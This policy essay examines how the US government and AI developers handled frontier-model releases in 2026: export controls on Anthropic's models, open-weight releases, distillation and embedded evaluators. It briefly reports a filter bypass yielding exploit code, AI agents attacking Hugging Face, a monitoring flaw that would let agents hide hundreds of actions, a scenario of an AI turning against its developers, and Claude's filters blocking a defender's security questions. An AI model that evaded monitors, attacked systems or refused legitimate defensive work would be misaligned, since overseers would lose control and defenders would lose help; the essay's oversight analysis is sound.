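A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against hacking requests, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs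 on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). But Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

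The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model's parameters, and the bureau has said since 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

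The government might answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its output. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. Controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

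### What the government feared

According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's filters that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and the company refused.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the partner as Amazon, one of the company's main investors and cloud suppliers. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. It described the work as routine for people who defend software.

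Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check its claim. The government has published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

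Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the process in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), asking whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them by the same standard. Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a power to block dangerous models, said the government should have that power under a transparent and fair process, but that this process did not qualify. It argued that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

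### How rivals fared, and how it ended

Some observers suspected that the order against Anthropic was a vendetta. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

Two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, though less harshly. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before its release, and at their request it limited the 26 June launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks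 early access*.

On the same day, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
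| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody until 26 June, then listed organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| Length of the public restriction | About 18 days | 13 days |
| Share of a two-month company lead | 30 percent | 21 percent |
| Share of a nine-month national lead | 7 percent | 5 percent |

The two companies lost similar amounts of time, so neither gained much on the other, but no policy ensured this. The percentages also overstate the effect on the national lead, because the government restricted access to finished models but did not limit training. The order probably slowed research mainly by cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been working on the problem the government wanted fixed. Meanwhile, Chinese models remained available everywhere. CEPA, a Washington think tank, judges that the order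 hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

The suspension did bring some safety work. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. But the underlying model was the one the government had suspended. An agency with a standard procedure could probably have obtained the new filter without a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of such a procedure, which leaves officials with emergency export controls and private pressure.

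OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government tests. Several news reports said the administration had approved the release, but the White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted". About a week later, when asked what would happen if the next developer declined to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Developers can therefore refuse a voluntary review, but they know that an order may follow.

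### The case for one national project

The government used its power in June to control who could use a model. Some writers want it to take charge of development as well, because a single project would have no American rival. In the standard example, a company with a two-month lead over its American rivals could then plan around the full nine-month national lead.

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading developers and cloud companies might join through contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and did not expect outright nationalisation. In his view, private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, and no chief executive should command superintelligence. He also thought the project could spend part of its lead on safety while AI was rapidly improving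 itself.

Contracts would also spare the government the cost of buying the companies. The Constitution requires it to pay fairly for property it takes, and Anthropic's shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at their offer price. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, but it did not have to buy out an existing industry.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a more forceful method. The scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, discovers that its most advanced AI is working against its developers. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government officials decides to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power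 from 20 to 50 percent. Researchers use the larger lead to train safer systems whose reasoning people can read.

An increase from 20 to 50 percent is two and a half times as much compute. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, it would add roughly five to ten months to the lead over China, so the project could slow down for several months without losing any of its current lead. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the rule compares companies that have long had different amounts of compute, and chips set up for one company's software would take time to become useful to another.

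The scenario does not recommend this plan. Its authors said they did not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending, and that this ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment. Whether humanity survives in the scenario depends largely on the committee's decision. In the other ending, the same officials keep racing and the AI eventually kills everyone.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed the idea in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). It compared one project with several on three main points:

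- **Racing.** A single project would end competition among Western developers, but it might also alarm China and make the international race more intense.
- **Security.** One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more government help. It would also be a more attractive target, and China might try to steal from it sooner and harder.
- **Concentration of power.** Several developers can limit one another, because none of them alone controls the most capable AI. The leaders of a single project would face fewer checks.

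Forethought thought the overall answer very unclear, but tentatively guessed that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

The June episode supports its concern about power. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could switch that evening to an older Claude model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only one American developer, the same letter could have cut off every customer from the best American models, and there would have been no rival American model to test for the same behaviour. Anthropic's defence depended on being able to test GPT-5.5.

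The government can help protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them, which weakens the security argument for a single project. It could also end the domestic race without one by directing every developer to slow down equally. This would keep several developers in place, but officials would have to treat them equally, which they did not do in June. Unlike equal direction, a merger can lengthen the lead by pooling compute.

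### Whether the government would spend the lead

Trump has rejected pacing since September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes this has little reason to spend a lead on safety, but he may still intervene to protect the lead. Lutnick's June letter fits this pattern, since it kept Anthropic's models from foreigners without restricting what Anthropic built.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to a Trump post quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

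The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also examine how companies report breaches and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It is not a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

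Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who opposes an antitrust exemption, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Better incident reports could give these officials evidence for slowing down. But their instructions do not mention using any of the lead for safety, and the officials most likely to act on a warning have their own reasons to want the models.

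Aschenbrenner wanted a national project partly so that democracies would get superintelligence first and could use it to deter their enemies. If the government controlled the leading project, the officials deciding how long to test a system would also want to use it for intelligence and war. A private company has a commercial reason to hurry, but it can still refuse the military, as Anthropic did in February. A project run by the Pentagon would be much less likely to refuse.

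Despite the administration's enthusiasm for speed, officials took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. They acted because they thought the models could help foreign hackers, a danger they already understood. Misalignment has not prompted similar restrictions, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. The administration responded to that incident and others with an accord that leaves each developer in charge of its own controls.

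If Clayton's report recommends government testing of every new model for up to 30 days, as the June order envisages, each developer could lose up to a month per release, although research could continue during testing. The delay would use more of the company lead than of the national lead, and the government would have to treat every developer the same way. Kessler has said he expects the government to write more rules for frontier releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

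## Open-weight releases by American companies

Every way of spending the national lead depends on Chinese developers being unable to get what American companies hold back. That condition fails when an American developer publishes a strong model's parameters. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The next day Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, published Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that anyone may download, modify and build into commercial products, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Amazon had not signed the White House Accord, and no agreement obliged it to wait.

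Amazon cannot take Ergo back, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI warns that openly releasing models with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### How far behind the American open models are

American developers led in open-weight models while Meta's Llama series was strong, but Chinese developers then overtook them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's AI Models To Be Available On Amazon's AWS For First Time* reported that OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, its first open-weight releases in more than five years. The larger model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's closed o1 had passed that score the previous December, so gpt-oss-120b was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for gpt-oss-120b, 135 to 148, includes the score of the closed o3. If gpt-oss-120b matched o3, the gap would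 be under four months.

Estimates for later American releases are rougher, and some rest on the developers' own tests.

| Release | Date | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About seven and a half months |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | March 2026 | More than the best Chinese open models |
| Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling | July 2026 | More than the best Chinese open models |
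| Meta's Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Up to a year |
| Reflection AI's Beam | October 2026 | About 8 to 11 months |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | Three to seven months |

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, judges open models from Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to be worse than Chinese ones. Muse Glimmer can run on a computer with a single graphics card, and Epoch found that models of that size match the frontier within a year. Reflection says that Beam reasons about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Business Standard*, "Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models"). AISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so Beam would be 8 to 11 months behind if it also equals GLM-5.2 at hacking. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released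 in April, but not GPT-6 Astra, released in September (*Business Standard*, "Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model").

Epoch's general estimate that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag by four months uses a lenient standard. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright makes the lag six months. Epoch made the general estimate in May 2026 and has not updated it since. Narrower estimates are longer, at six to seven months for hacking in October and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

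The true lag may be longer than four months, because open developers tend to tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

### Four months out of nine

Suppose the national lead is nine months, as in the standard example, and an American company publishes models four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese developers can download each model on the day it appears. They are then four months behind the American frontier, instead of nine, in everything the model can do. The United States has lost five months of its lead without spending any of it on safety. If the open model were seven months behind, the loss would be two months, and if it were nine or more months behind, there would be no loss.

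Open models trail the leading company by four months, while its closest closed American rival trails by two. If the leading company slows down alone, that rival will therefore overtake it before an open model catches up. Open releases limit how long companies can slow down only once the leading ones have found a way to do so together.

Suppose the leading American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese developers and agree to stop training for that long, while an open-weight developer four months behind them carries on. After four months it reaches their level and publishes a model as capable as the ones they are still studying. If the open-weight developer joins the agreement but promises only to stop training, it can still publish the model it has. Chinese developers would then need about four months at the usual pace to reach the leaders, instead of nine. An agreement or a law has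 to cover publication as well as training to protect the whole lead.

The same four months limit how long defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities. For example, Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, had fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a repair also reveals the flaw. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs that the developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to write repairs and get them onto people's computers before an open model with the same skill appears.

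### What the parameters leave out

Someone who downloads a model's parameters does not get the training data, the training code or its developers' experience. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* notes that some people in the industry reserve the term "open-source" for releases that include the code and data. To build a better model, a Chinese developer would still need its own methods and a great deal of computing power, which Anthropic considers the main constraint on Chinese companies. The five-month loss in the example therefore applies to what the published model can do, and the American lead in building the next model could remain largely intact.

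But the parameters do contain the result of the computing used to train them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train gpt-oss-120b, and that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train V3.2. DeepSeek could evidently afford a training run of about that size, so OpenAI's release saved it little. GPT-5 took perhaps 13 times as much computing as gpt-oss-120b, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. If an American company published a model trained with that much computing, it would give Chinese developers the result of a training run most of them could not afford.

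Chinese companies could also build on American open-weight models. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, did the reverse when it used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the base of its own model. If a published American model could do much of the work of AI research, it would also make up for some of the expertise those Chinese companies lack.

Running a large model takes hardware too. At one byte per parameter, Ergo fills about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Smaller models need much less, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models help China put AI into its factories without the most advanced chips. The factories then produce industrial data that American developers lack. Comparing the two countries' best models would miss that advantage.

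### Whether an American release adds anything

The nine-month example assumes that the American open model is better than anything Chinese developers have, which usually hasn't been true. Eleven days before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scored five points higher on Epoch's index, equivalent to more than four months of progress. If Chinese open models are only four months behind the frontier, the national lead in those abilities is already four months, and releasing an American open model at the same level doesn't shorten it.

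Chinese developers may not need American model weights to keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company, which has worked on this line of models since 2021, is very good at building them.

Ergo may be an exception. It beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's test, but a company's test of its own product is not reliable evidence. Meta could be a larger exception. Its closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April, 3.5 points above the best Chinese model that Epoch had scored that month, a gap equal to about three months of progress. Meta did not publish Muse Spark's parameters, but in August it said it would publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

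### Why American companies want open models

American businesses already depend on Chinese open models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Uren takes the figure from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China. The report warns that such data may understate Chinese models' use, because OpenRouter cannot count the models that companies run on their own machines. But American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

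Price is a large part of the appeal. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, although the saving per task is often smaller. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* reports a comparison on 6,800 tasks in which the models that were cheaper per token cost more on a third of the tasks, because they took longer and sometimes failed. Companies also value the freedom to modify a model. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it only limited flexibility.

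The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want a national programme to support American open models with public computing power, shared testing and government purchases. If Washington restricted American open models instead, companies such as Airbnb would probably keep using Chinese ones. The restrictions would then protect part of the lead but leave American businesses more dependent on China.

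Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack, because Claude's filters block many security questions. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to The American Conservative. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Closed developers could meet part of the need by giving vetted defenders models with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but vetting may take too long for a company already under attack, as Hugging Face was.

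In July, Nvidia signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter argues that American leadership depends more on spreading AI through every sector than on any single frontier model. Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models, because they need chips to do it. It has also invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab.

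Zuckerberg finds it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only extreme concentration of power is safe. This concern is the strongest objection to keeping every capable model closed, and it resembles Forethought's objection to a single national project. It is weaker against a delay of some months, after which everyone gets the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would give up leadership in open models to other countries.

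### Distillation leaks closed models too

Competitors can gain a model's abilities by training on its answers, even if its parameters are secret. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. House chairmen say federal investigators have found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

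The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens the American lead by about six and a half months, more than the five months lost in the example. By that measure, the United States has lost more of its lead through its closed models than through its open ones, since most of the American open models were behind the Chinese ones.

A closed developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Someone who has a model's parameters can generate as many answers as their chips allow and see all of the reasoning, and the developer cannot stop them.

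Reducing distillation would therefore mean that open releases give away more of the national lead. If the lead grew from nine months to 12 as a result, an American open model four months behind the frontier would give away eight months of it instead of five.

The House chairmen want to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, but they also want a lawful way for American open developers to train on the output of frontier models. These proposals conflict, because Chinese developers could download the resulting open models and gain much of what the crackdown had denied them. Uren likes the lawful training route and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. The companies would be protecting their business, but they would also have a good argument that it could shrink the national lead.

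### Thresholds for release

A developer or regulator could withhold the weights of any model that exceeds a set level of dangerous ability, for example in hacking or biology. Evaluators would need to test the model with its refusals removed, since users will remove them. Meta has accepted a voluntary version, in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

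If the testers missed a dangerous use, the mistake would be permanent. A strict threshold would also deny defenders the models most useful to them.

A relative threshold would sacrifice less. An American developer could publish any model no more capable than the best one Chinese developers already had, which in the example would give away none of the lead. This would satisfy much of the House chairmen's wish for an American substitute. However, Chinese developers would then set the limit for American open models, and they could raise it by publishing a dangerous model. Regulators would also need better measurements of capability than they have. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index in November, while on the Artificial Analysis index it was about ten points behind.

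### Delayed release

The Chinese company Z.ai has already tried delaying a model's release. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), and held back the parameters while it finished its safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By mid-October Epoch was counting GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

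In the example, an American developer four months behind the frontier would have to wait another five months to protect the whole national lead. By then its model would be nine months behind, and businesses could already download Chinese models that were as good. A large company such as Amazon could sell access to the model through its cloud service in the meantime. A start-up would find the wait harder. Arcee AI spent much of its remaining cash training a single open-weight model, and might not have survived five months without releasing it.

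A shorter delay would protect less of the lead but might still be worthwhile for security. Two months of early access for defenders, as with Mythos in the spring, would be useful even if Chinese developers caught up soon afterwards.

### Rules that cover open developers

Voluntary limits depend on each publisher's cooperation, and companies that sell chips or cloud services gain from publishing open-weight models. A uniform mandate could bind all American publishers, but the government has so far treated open models more leniently than closed ones. In July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open models, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026). In August the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

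That exemption is backwards, because early testing matters more for open models than for closed ones. If officials discover a danger in a closed model after release, they can order the company to withdraw it, as Lutnick did in June. With an open model, they have to find the danger before publication.

The American Conservative suspects that the real target of pacing rules is open models, potentially the greatest long-term competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. The suspicion is fair, because both companies would gain from a rule that kept free alternatives off the market. Congress could reduce that gain by restricting only models more capable than the best Chinese ones and letting each restriction expire once Chinese developers catch up.

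The rule would also have to depend on what a model can do, not only on who made it. The revenue and budget tests in Anthropic's draft bill would probably cover Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, but would not cover a company as small as Arcee. If Congress also let small developers train on the output of frontier models, as the House chairmen suggest, one of them could publish a model close to the frontier while remaining too small for the law to apply.

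## Checking that the time is not competed away

A slowdown can apply to every American developer, including those that publish their models' parameters, and still free no time for safety, because companies can comply and keep competing in ways it does not restrict. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier did the same in a verifiable way. Its rivals could reasonably ask the same of Anthropic.

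### Four ways around a slowdown

A developer that postpones its largest training run can use the same chips for smaller runs, or for more reinforcement learning on a model it already has. Sceptics asked whether Anthropic's delay in November was partly a shift of this kind. If the total computing power a company uses to make its models more capable stays level while the big run waits, the company has mostly rearranged its work.

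A company can also keep a model from customers but use it in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and links the company's recent acceleration to them. Records of how heavily researchers and their AI agents use each model would show this internal use. Outsiders see signs of it only later, if the company releases a model unusually far ahead of its last one.

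If a rule limits computing power, a company can move its researchers to work on better algorithms, which get more capability out of each chip. An examiner could check for this by testing whether the company's newer models score higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power.

Finally, researchers and investors may leave for companies the rule doesn't cover. Every member of an agreement could then comply while the most advanced work moved elsewhere. Much of the evidence for this is public, including where departing staff go and which new companies raise money or rent large numbers of chips. These signs appear before a new company's test scores catch up, when there may still be time to extend the rule to that company.

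### What can be checked, and by whom

| Measure | Who can see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | The company, its cloud supplier and evaluators inside the company | Better algorithms |
| Start of a training run | The company and evaluators inside it; investors, if a filing mentions it | Work that the company calls a test or a smaller run |
| Internal use of a new model | The company and evaluators with access to its records | Capabilities research that the company classes as safety work |
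| Staff moved to safety work | The company and evaluators inside it | What the staff achieve |
| Rate of capability gain | Anyone, for released models; evaluators, for unreleased ones | Abilities that the tests do not cover |

Cloud suppliers are a weak check on Google because it owns its data centres and designs many of its own chips. Only someone inside the company can say what is happening on most of these measures.

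The rate of capability gain is the hardest measure to evade, because smaller runs, internal use and better algorithms all raise it. But when METR spent eleven weeks measuring Anthropic's rate, the margin of error was too wide to show whether a company had honoured a six-week delay. To check that, an examiner needs dated records of training runs and model use.

### Examiners inside the company

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank examiners, who have a legal right to see a bank's records and whose agencies can order the bank to change. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it repaired its controls, because staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. The limit lasted about seven years. Capping a company's growth until its controls improve is close to what supporters of pacing want for AI.

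Examiners with access to a company may still fail to act on what they find. Examiners had found many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

AI evaluators have no legal right to enter a company and cannot order it to do anything. They can publish some of their findings, which bank examiners generally cannot. The employee-like access that Amodei promised in September 2026 was meant to let evaluators assess how Anthropic trains its models, as well as the finished models. He called it the key step in verifying any promise to pace development, and Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI.

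Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, then admitted a team from METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team received company computers and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the time of its admission, METR was the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

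CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a smaller version that OpenAI had tried in the summer. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Team | Access | Publication |
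|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One person from each | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; they could not disclose what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, from 15 October | Six people | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |
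| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The company chooses which resources each assessment needs, so evaluators cannot look around as an employee can. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is useful, but a company breaking a promise to slow down would be unlikely to confirm the breach.

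Anthropic's terms are better, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with banking is unfavorable to the company, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people could probably check the dates of a few training runs, but not while also reading everything a frontier developer writes about its models.

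Companies limit access partly because they fear evaluators will take secrets to rivals. The evaluators' security matters too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Having evaluators work on company-issued devices, as OpenAI did in the summer, addresses much of this concern.

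METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to tell whether both are holding back. But if it told one company about the other's training plans, it would be passing information between competitors, which carries antitrust risk. The companies would have to agree on a narrow report, perhaps a statement of whether each had kept to its published limit.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, doubts that anyone is ready to audit safety. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor's approval would rest on private judgement. She wants companies to publish the evidence instead. Her objection applies less to checks on time, because an examiner can establish when a training run began without measuring how dangerous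 the model is.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside measurement of a developer's pace on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had arranged this work before it promised embedded evaluators, and on less generous terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, including data on unreleased models.

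METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

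Overall, METR judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not entirely agree. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

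METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a company now moving at twice its old pace would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The evidence for the 80 percent is weaker than the evidence for the speed. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave the polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally. METR had asked Anthropic in May for better surveys and for evidence that would give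 earlier warning.

If these estimates are right, a delay of weeks gains less than it used to. Suppose a company stopped all progress for six weeks and then resumed at twice its old pace. Six weeks after restarting, it would be as far along as if it had kept going at its old pace.

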